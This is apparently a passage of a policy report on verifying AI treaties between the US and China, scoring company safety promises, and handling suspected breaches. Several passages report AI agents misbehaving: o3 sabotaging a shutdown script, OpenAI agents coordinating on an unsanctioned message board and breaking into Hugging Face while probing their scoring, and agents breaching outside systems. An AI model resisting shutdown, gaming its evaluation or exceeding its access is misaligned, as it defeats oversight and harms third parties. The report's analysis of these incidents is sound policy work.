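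Dodge and Hochberg think that meaningful inspection is almost impossible because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a type of weapon. In a single day, the same model could write a legal brief, draft fraudulent emails and help design a protein, with "no inspectable change in inventory". They point out that governments already struggle to enforce export controls. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services.

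Their alternative is for the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and expertise, while developing their own AI as quickly as possible. They cite estimates that the West's control over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

The example of the versatile model is a good argument against counting equipment to control how people use AI. It is a much weaker argument against a cap on training, because a large training run occupies many chips for weeks, and recomputation examines the work itself. Dodge and Hochberg also say that proprietary models make effective verification impossible. An article in Lawfare explains how A could run an agreed test on its secret data and let B confirm the result without seeing the data. That answers the objection in principle, but nobody has yet shown that such a system would withstand a government's best hackers.

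Distrust of China does not by itself settle the argument. Scher and colleagues also assume that the parties don't trust each other, which is why verification is a key part of their draft treaty. The Versailles example supports a different conclusion from the one Dodge and Hochberg draw. By their own account, other governments knew about Germany's violations but lacked the political will to enforce the treaty, a problem that better inspectors would not have solved.

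Denying chips to China also requires Washington to know where the chips are. If smuggling makes a treaty hard to check, it makes export controls hard to enforce too. But a treaty needs more reliable checks, because one large secret training run that goes undetected could leave the honest party behind, while export controls that stop most shipments still slow China down.

Better inspection would not resolve the objection about America's lead. Even if China complied perfectly, a cap that applied equally to both countries would let it catch up, because American developers would reach the cap first and then have to wait. Whether that is worth accepting depends mainly on how dangerous unrestrained development would be. Dodge and Hochberg take some of the danger seriously. They cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model, when not explicitly told to allow a shutdown, sabotaged the shutdown script in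 79 of 100 runs. But they do not explain how developing AI as fast as possible would leave time to fix this.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose both developing verification technology and extending the American lead, partly to strengthen Washington's position in negotiations. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would feel large enough. Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead before slowing down, but none had a clear answer when asked how far.

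### What inspectors cannot replace

Checking can replace trust in a leader's word. As long as the taps keep running and the inspectors keep their access, B doesn't need to know whether A's president is sincere or what the next president will want. B also doesn't need to guess which faction might cheat, because a forbidden run uses chips and electricity whether a company or an army orders it.

But A has to let the inspectors in. In the United States, the companies would have to accept foreign equipment in their data centres, or Congress would have to compel them. The armed forces would have to consent too. Even if they all agreed, a later president could change policy. Doing so secretly would be harder, because B would notice if the president expelled the inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as happens with nuclear inspections.

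Both governments also lack the institutions to do this checking. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, report that the main American agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. China has broad powers over its companies but divides responsibility among several bodies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI. American inspectors might therefore not know which Chinese agency could let them into a data centre.

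The technology has attracted some interest in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on the website of a Tsinghua University research centre, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove facts about AI systems to outsiders without revealing a model's weights or data. But official talks have been much less ambitious. The two governments held a single round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024, and ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that foreign ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the incident channel and other limited results of September's summit may be close to the most that relations currently allow.

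Better tools might change this, because leaders are more likely to consider a race inevitable if they cannot check an agreement. Cankaya makes this argument in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* but found no consensus on how much a tested system would affect political decisions.

A pilot would help to find out. Cankaya's research note suggests starting with a data centre that only serves customers. Monitoring one would be technically easier than monitoring a training run and would expose fewer of the company's research secrets. The company's managers, its security staff and probably its government would still have to agree to let outsiders install the taps. A is unlikely to get their consent for 200 data centres if it can't get it for one.

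## Checking the safety promises of AI companies

Network taps and power meters can show how much computing a company has done, but not whether it tested a new model properly or would have held the model back after a bad result. Outsiders learn about these internal decisions mainly from what the company promises and what its staff later reveal.

Government B, or a rival company, can grade such a promise by asking:

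1. Is it specific enough for two strangers to agree on whether the company has broken it?
2. Who can change it?
3. What would breaking it cost?
4. Who would notice?

The promise "We will develop AI responsibly" is too vague to check. "We will not release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it for 30 days" is specific, and the laboratory would notice a breach. But even this promise is worth little if the company's managers can withdraw it before the 30 days are over.

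### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities and for responding if it finds them. Anthropic released the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Few company promises have been as specific, but Anthropic designed the tests, judged the results and could amend the policy.

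Anthropic has amended the policy several times. In May 2025, shortly before releasing the first model to need the policy's next level of security, it changed that level to no longer require protection against some attacks by insiders. In February 2026, version 3 dropped the promise to pause even if other companies did not. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it both led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

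Both conditions of Anthropic's promise may since have come true. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as "currently winning" the AI race. In the same month, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Anthropic later postponed its next training run by at least six weeks. Outsiders can't tell whether it did so to keep its promise, because only Anthropic judges whether the conditions hold.

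Other companies have also made their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was less demanding, and said only that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

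California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers can still change their framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does more to discourage them from secretly ignoring their framework than from openly weakening it.

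Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as proof that a company will submit one document to satisfy the law and keep another "for real". A cautious lawyer would probably recommend the same arrangement, because each promise added to the legal document could lead to a fine. B should check which document contains the promise it cares about.

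### When a condition becomes an escape

A company can reasonably make a safety promise conditional on what its rivals do. If a rival has already released a model that will help anyone design a pathogen, refusing such requests protects few people, because an attacker can use the rival's model instead.

Accidents are different because a company's precautions still reduce the total risk when a rival is careless. If two companies each run an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of a model, the chance of at least one accident is 19 percent. If one company's precautions nearly eliminated its own risk, the total would fall to about 10 percent. A clause that relaxes safeguards against both dangers is therefore too broad.

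Anthropic argues that a careful company that falls far behind loses its influence over how others build AI, and this argument applies to both kinds of danger. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will be careful.

The trigger also matters. If a release by any single rival lets companies relax their safeguards, everyone's safeguards depend on the least careful developer. Suppose a company has five rivals, each with an independent 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards in a given year. If one release is enough, there is a 41 percent chance that the company will be allowed to relax its safeguards within the year. If it has to wait for three of the five, the chance is below 1 percent.

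A sensible condition would also work in both directions. Government A's offer in the first section, to hold back for as long as B did, was of this kind. OpenAI's clause allows weaker safeguards when a rival is careless but does not require stronger ones when rivals become more careful. A company that meant its clause as a condition could promise to restore its safeguards once the rival had fixed the problem, and let an outsider decide whether the clause applied. It would need legal advice first, because a promise that depends on competitors' conduct may raise antitrust problems.

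### How companies scored on earlier pledges

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included outside testing and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies based on what they had made public.

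The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means a company disclosed nothing that counted, so a company with excellent security that never discussed it would have scored zero.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to assess the risks of their models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. They also promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

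*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52 percent. Almost none of the companies said what level of ability would make them pause development.

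Neither study could establish whether companies kept their promises in private, because one measured disclosure and the other measured the quality of documents. An apparent breach became public in March 2025, when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing a report on its safety tests. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Google received some bad publicity but was not fined.

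Governments also let their own promises lapse. At the Seoul summit, they agreed to identify the thresholds at which AI risks would become severe. According to Transformer's *Leaked*, a leaked draft of the statement for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, did not build on this or any other earlier commitment.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised four layers of control:

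- The company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the auditors' reports and oversees repairs.

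The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who attended but did not sign.

The Accord has no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered. The Accord's best feature is probably the board committee, because it makes a few named directors responsible for acting on bad news, but they are directors of the company whose product they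 might have to delay.

The text also says that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Lawmakers now have a list of controls that six large companies have already called critical, and a company that later opposed a law requiring them would have to explain why.

The Paris Call followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. The additional countries may have signed later, since the declaration remains open, but that would not explain the missing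 company. Anyone checking the commitments should first ask each company whether it signed.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed only the Accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion.

The verbs in the Paris text show how firm each promise is. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use. They only "acknowledge" the danger that someone will remove a model's safeguards, and "recognize" the importance of internal monitoring and of reporting lines that protect their researchers.

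Even the firmer promises leave companies a lot of discretion. Companies must be able to shut a model down, but the text includes no conditions that would require them to do so. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and also "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could therefore comply by continuing what it already does. The signatories also promise strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this promise has little effect in a country without such standards.

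| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Is it specific? | It lists four layers of control, but no common tests or risk limits | It covers shutdown mechanisms and publication of results, but heavily qualifies outside testing |
| Who can change it? | Any company can leave | Any company can stop complying |
| What does a breach cost? | Bad publicity, but no legal penalty | Bad publicity, but no agreed sanction |
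| Who would notice? | The company's own auditors and board committee | Outside evaluators where companies admit them, and whistleblowers if governments create the promised channels |

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that the declaration's content was what the world needed but would never work without regulators to follow up. The Paris Call could still help if its signatories create the public collection of test results that it promises. Outsiders could then compare the companies' results, whereas the two scorecards compared only the companies' disclosures and the quality of their frameworks.

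### Embedded evaluators

Outside testers usually examine a finished model for a limited time. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to the company. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who would check whether it followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both its models and how it trained them. OpenAI promised to do the same. In November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposed that American law require them across the industry.

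Embedded evaluators could make other promises easier to check. For example, an evaluator with access to a company's records could find out whether managers had overruled the safety team. A company that expected the evaluator to notice a broken promise would have more reason to keep its promises.

However, "employee-like" is vague. Employees have different levels of access, and a company could give an evaluator only as much as its receptionist has. Mowshowitz called Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments excellent, but later concluded that neither company was providing the full access it had promised. Both companies have intellectual property to protect, and admitting outsiders is expensive and inconvenient. Governments face the same problem when they admit arms inspectors.

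Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government examiners work alongside the staff of large banks. Karpf objects that these examiners are there only because the law requires it, and that the arrangement would not work without the threat of severe fines.

| | Embedded bank examiners in the United States | Embedded evaluators at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Why are they there? | The law requires banks to admit them | The company invites them |
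| Who pays? | Mostly the banks, through compulsory fees | Donors, the company or both |
| Who can remove them? | Their own agency | The company, by ending their access |
| What can they publish? | Very little, because their findings are confidential | Whatever their agreement with the company allows |
| What if the company ignores them? | Their agency can order changes and impose fines | They can complain to the board, and in public if their agreement allows it |

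Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that an evaluator who did similar work for a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the evaluators earned as much as Anthropic's staff, the money would probably come from funders with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron, where the accounting firm failed to expose fraud. Enron chose its auditor and paid it about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for non-audit work.

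METR, the non-profit that Amodei names as a possible evaluator, partly addresses this problem because it has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It raised funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, enough to pay about 177 people $400,000 each for a year if it had no other expenses. It could therefore pay some evaluators well without Anthropic's money. But it would struggle to match the eight- and nine-figure packages that companies offer top engineers, and its staff might hope to work for those companies later. A waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had assessed would reduce the temptation.

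The banking comparison suggests that whether a company can dismiss its evaluator matters more than who pays the evaluator. Banks pay for their own supervision, but they cannot replace an examiner they dislike. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". This seems the strongest objection to voluntary evaluation.

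A contract could discourage a company from dismissing its evaluators by giving them the right to announce, without the company's approval, that it had reduced or ended their access. B would then know that something had changed, even if the evaluators couldn't explain why. The contract could also set a minimum term and require the company's board to approve ending it early.

Evaluators' freedom to publish is harder to settle. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could release. This arrangement gave METR access it might not otherwise have had, but it also allowed companies to withhold evidence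 merely because it was embarrassing. A better rule would let a company remove trade secrets but not change the conclusions, and let the evaluator state whether the removals had made the report misleading.

Even a well-informed evaluator may achieve little without the power to compel changes. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. They had noticed many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

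Karpf and Amodei both want legal requirements, but they disagree over whether the voluntary arrangement is a useful beginning or a way to avoid real oversight. Karpf believes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. This is not quite fair when it comes to embedded evaluators, since Amodei wants governments to require them and has written that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

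Amodei favors beginning voluntarily because he thinks good practices spread. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He reports that those companies then become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic's evaluators is consistent with this. Mowshowitz likes the method but notes that candidates may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also doubts that Anthropic's best practices are good enough to justify its race to stay ahead.

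B can learn more from what the companies lobby for. Karpf's suspicion becomes less plausible if they support a law that gives evaluators access that companies can't revoke, and more plausible if they support evaluators only while participation remains voluntary.

### What staff and investors reveal

Employees are often the only people who can tell that a company isn't keeping a promise. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured, over four years, to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. The figure was specific, but outsiders couldn't check how much the team received. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never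 received the promised amount.

A few weeks later, current and former employees of leading AI companies warned in an open letter that the companies could not be relied on to share information about risks voluntarily, and asked for better protection for whistleblowers. The letter was stronger evidence of division within the companies than the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic endorsed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). When staff publicly agree with their managers, outsiders learn little about whether the company is keeping its promises.

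The absence of public resignations is also weak evidence that a company is keeping its safety promises. Suppose B thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company is keeping them. B also thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a senior safety researcher would resign in public protest within a year if the company were keeping its promises, and a 30 percent chance if it were not. One such resignation would lower B's estimate to 33 percent, while a year without one would raise it only to 66 percent. If restrictive contracts made such a resignation five times less likely in both cases, a year without one would raise the estimate only to 61 percent.

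OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, could cost former employees their vested shares if they criticised the company, until journalists reported the terms in 2024. B should therefore find out what staff are free to say before it treats their silence as reassuring. When employees leave, B should also look at what they allege and not just at the fact that they left, because people leave over pay, exhaustion or personal quarrels as well as broken promises.

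Employees can also oppose restraint. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Many employees held shares they hoped to sell soon at a high price, although loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's poor explanation may have mattered as much. The board had the formal power to remove its chief executive but could not use it without losing most of the company's employees.

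A stock market listing gives more people a financial reason to resist a slowdown. Karpf argued that Amodei was evidently not worried enough about AI to delay Anthropic's listing, and the company's shares began trading in November 2026. But a listing also makes some false promises riskier for the company, because American investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important. A company could be sued, for example, if it secretly abandoned a safeguard while telling investors it was still in place. A listing does less to stop a company from dropping a safeguard openly, because that carries much less legal risk.

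### How others misread a company's signals

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET study, examined how AI companies try to show restraint. One example was the detailed account of risks that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers welcomed the document, but it did little to persuade a wider audience that OpenAI put safety first. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier, intending it as a modest research preview, and competitors had responded by rushing out their own products. That release was OpenAI's most influential signal, though the company had not meant to send it.

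Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot, Claude, until a competitor released something similar. The study treated this as a costly signal of restraint, since Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. But the public could hardly notice an unreleased product, and an outsider might have concluded that Claude wasn't ready. Restraint is easier to recognise if a company first shows a trusted evaluator what it could release, then explains why it is waiting.

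Helen Toner, one of the study's three authors, sat on OpenAI's board. Altman complained to her that the paper criticised OpenAI while praising a competitor, and their dispute helped sour relations before the board dismissed him. He evidently thought a director's words could damage the company even in an academic paper.

Foreign officials can misread these signals even more easily. CSET warns that they may lack the technical context to judge what a company has given up, and that companies and governments may weigh sacrifices differently. A six-week delay in training could look like a major sacrifice to an engineer and an ordinary scheduling change to a diplomat. Signals are more credible when those from companies and their government are compatible, unlike Amodei's and Trump's statements about a slowdown in September 2026. CSET recommends that governments rehearse such situations in tabletop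 exercises and discuss them with their competitors, so each side learns beforehand what the other would count as a sacrifice.

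## Responding to a suspected breach when the culprit may be a faction

Suppose country B's inspectors confirm that a data centre in country A did a training run above the agreed limit. B knows that somebody in A broke the promise, but not who. Sanctions might stop a president who ordered the run. If the president didn't know about it, the same sanctions would mostly help the people in A who wanted the agreement to fail.

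### Four kinds of breach

A's leaders may have ordered the run. They may have tolerated it, either by letting it continue after they learned of it or by deliberately not asking. An agency or company may have carried it out behind their backs. Or the breach may have been an accident, as when a scheduling error lets a permitted run continue past the limit.

| Kind of breach | What A's leaders knew | Evidence that would point to it | What might prevent another |
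|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Everything important | Government money, or several agencies working together | A penalty larger than the gain |
| Tolerated | Enough to stop it, or enough to start asking | Warnings that the leaders ignored, and no action against the culprits | A penalty for looking away |
| Unauthorised | Nothing | Records that deceived A's own regulators as well as B's inspectors | Better policing inside A |
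| Accidental | Nothing until afterwards | A prompt report and a fault that engineers can reproduce | Repairs and safer procedures |

Each of these clues can mislead. Leaders who ordered a breach can arrest a scapegoat, and innocent leaders may cover up an accident because it embarrasses them. A breach can also change from one kind to another. For example, an unauthorised breach becomes a tolerated one if A's president discovers a company's secret run in its second week and lets it finish.

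### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. In 1974 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian network of laboratories and factories that came to employ 30,000 to 40,000 people and secretly worked on weapons for the military. Few officials knew the whole story. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the top-level decisions had been made, and many of the diplomats who defended the Soviet record apparently did not know about the weapons work.

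Foreign governments took more than a decade to work out what the programme was. In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a centre of military industry. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1980 the United States said it suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. In the mid-1980s the US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* concluded that the Soviets were developing and producing biological agents, and reported no reduction in this work since the convention took effect.

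In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. His account implied that the Soviet biological weapons programme was about ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected.

By the end of 1989 the American and British governments had good evidence of a breach but were much less sure whom to blame. Mikhail Gorbachev was cutting nuclear weapons and opening up Soviet politics, and it was reasonable to wonder whether his generals were deceiving him. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had provided a precedent that October, when he publicly admitted that a radar station near Krasnoyarsk violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and said the leadership had taken years to learn the truth.

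The American and British governments complained in private, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* dates their first joint protest to mid-March 1990, though another account puts it in April. The Center's account also counts as many as fifteen more occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior American and British figures pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the programme.

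Soviet documents that the National Security Archive, an American research group, posted in 2010 make it hard to believe that Gorbachev was deceived. Shevardnadze knew of the concealment and took part in discussing it. So did the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw military industry. Zaikov sent Gorbachev a memo on biological weapons on 15 May 1990. The Politburo's discussions went back to November 1986, when the proposal was to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme.

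Shevardnadze's officials nevertheless drafted a flat denial, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), for his meeting with the US secretary of state, James Baker, on 1 August 1990. It reads, "We have no biological weapons." American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the illegal work was continuing.

The programme therefore began as a breach ordered from above, and by the late 1980s the leadership was at least tolerating it. Its secrecy within the Soviet government fooled outsiders because they could meet officials who really knew nothing about it. B should give little weight to the sincerity of A's diplomats unless it knows what they are allowed to see.

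By the summer of 1990, Washington and London had told Gorbachev about the work in their private protests, so whatever he knew in 1989, ignorance could no longer explain why it continued. They could have made more use of that advantage. B can rule out ignorance in the same way by giving A's leader a documented warning. If the breach continues after a reasonable time, B can then ask whether the leader is unwilling or unable to stop it.

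Boris Yeltsin may have been unable to control the Russian military. In 1992 he admitted the violation and ordered an end to the programme. He also agreed to let American and British experts visit military laboratories, but the military never let them in.

### Do most breaches need punishment?

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that states usually mean to keep their agreements, since they negotiate them to suit their own interests. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or changes in circumstances that take time to deal with. For such breaches, sanctions are a poor remedy because they are expensive to impose and don't make a government more able to comply. Chayes and Chayes preferred clearer rules, a forum for settling disputes, technical help and steady pressure on the offender to explain itself.

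Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states may comply so often because they promise so little. They measured the depth of an agreement by how much it changes what states would have done without it. If A and B agreed to a training cap that neither could reach for ten years, both would comply without any penalties, and the agreement would be nearly worthless.

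A deeper cap also makes cheating more tempting. Suppose a cap of depth *d* is worth 4*d* a year to each government while both comply, and a government that cheats gains *d*² before the other notices. If the other government responds by suspending cooperation, the cheater loses 4*d* for each year of the suspension. To deter cheating, the suspension must last at least *d*² ÷ (4*d*), or *d* ÷ 4, years. That is six months for a cap of depth 2 and two years for a cap of depth 8.

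The Soviet case fits this second account much better. The ban on biological weapons clearly covered Biopreparat's work, the government was able to obey it, and the convention contained no penalty that could have deterred a breach. But one spectacular breach is little evidence of how common such breaches are. Chayes and Chayes were describing ordinary treaties, in which late reports and muddled definitions are far more common than secret weapons programmes.

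For AI, I expect the mix to depend on the promise. A government that wants to avoid a crisis gives up little by agreeing to report incidents, so most failures to report will probably come from missing procedures. A training cap well below what developers could otherwise reach is a deep agreement, and B would be unwise to sign one that responded to violations only with technical assistance.

### Limited penalties and escape clauses

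Severe penalties can deter governments from making ambitious agreements when they cannot foresee what their supporters will demand. *Optimal Imperfection?* (Downs and Rocke 1995) makes this argument about trade. A government that signs a tariff agreement does not know which industries will later press it for protection, or how hard. If the penalty is harsh enough to deter every breach, the government must either obey and suffer serious political damage or start a trade war. A government that foresees this choice may refuse to sign, or sign only a shallow agreement. Downs and Rocke therefore saw the weak enforcement of the postwar trade rules as a sensible design, because moderate penalties stop routine cheating but let a government break the rules when the pressure is exceptional.

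Suppose that in nine years out of ten A would gain 20 by breaking the cap, and B would lose 40. In the tenth year, unusual pressure at home raises A's gain to 100. A penalty of 30 would deter A only in ordinary years. A penalty of 110 would deter A every year, but in the tenth year A would give up 100 to spare B a loss of 40. An escape clause could let A exceed the cap in any year if it first pays B 50. A would use the clause only in the tenth year, when it would gain 50 after the payment and B would be 10 better off than if A had obeyed the cap.

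The payment also deals with the problem of leaders exaggerating their troubles at home. A pays the same amount whether or not its legislature is really in revolt, so B does not have to judge whether it is.

An escape clause works only if money or some other concession can make up for the harm. A run that gave A a lasting military lead, or produced a model that nobody could control, might cost B 400 rather than 40. A would never pay 400 for a gain of 100, so it would use the clause only if the price were too low to compensate B, which would be dangerous. Escape clauses are better suited to obligations that A can make good later, such as a reporting deadline, a scheduled inspection or a limit on the number of chips switched on.

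In Downs and Rocke's model, governments also know that they are breaking the rules. But a company that secretly breaks A's promise will not ask A to use the escape clause, so penalties can influence the company only by changing how A's government deals with it.

### The accusation that Chinese companies copied American models

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba among the six. The agencies said the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless".

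A charge of "awareness" is much weaker than a charge of ordering a campaign. It could mean that officials approved of particular campaigns, that they knew of them and did nothing to stop them, or that they simply knew, as everyone in the industry does, that developers often learn from one another's models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing products. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

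The companies may well have broken those terms, but China's government had made no clear promise to prevent it. In that respect, the dispute is the kind Chayes and Chayes had in mind. The two governments could narrow it by agreeing on what to forbid, perhaps starting with fake accounts and attempts to get around a developer's blocks, which are easier to define than copying.

China's denial does little to settle who is right. Suppose Washington put the chance that the Chinese government knew at 70 percent before the denial. If a government that knew would deny it 98 percent of the time, and one that did not know would deny it 95 percent of the time, the denial raises the estimate only to 71 percent. Chinese regulators' next actions are far more informative. Washington could privately hand over account records and dates, then watch whether the campaigns stop. Beijing might still call the charge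 groundless in public while quietly telling the companies to stop.

### When AI agents break in without orders

AI companies had several accidental breaches in the summer of 2026. METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the break-in. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone, and they seem mainly to have been trying to learn how their evaluation was scored.

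Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

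Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. Suppose instead that the agent had entered a Chinese health database, and that Chinese investigators had traced it to an American company in July. They would have seen a skilled intrusion by a firm whose leaders regularly meet the president, followed by two months of silence. The evidence that it was an accident would have been in OpenAI's records, which the Chinese government could not examine.

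The opposite error is also possible, because a state could disguise a deliberate attack as the work of a runaway agent. An accused company should preserve its agents' instructions and activity logs from the first day and let an investigator whom both governments accept read them. Accidents also become a weaker excuse each time they recur. After a summer of such cases, a government that let companies keep running the same tests on machines that can reach the internet would be tolerating the next break-in, even if nobody wanted it.

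### The US–China incident channel

The two governments have begun setting up a way to explain such events to each other. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". The difference would matter only if one side later argued that the agreement did not cover an incident with an ordinary model.

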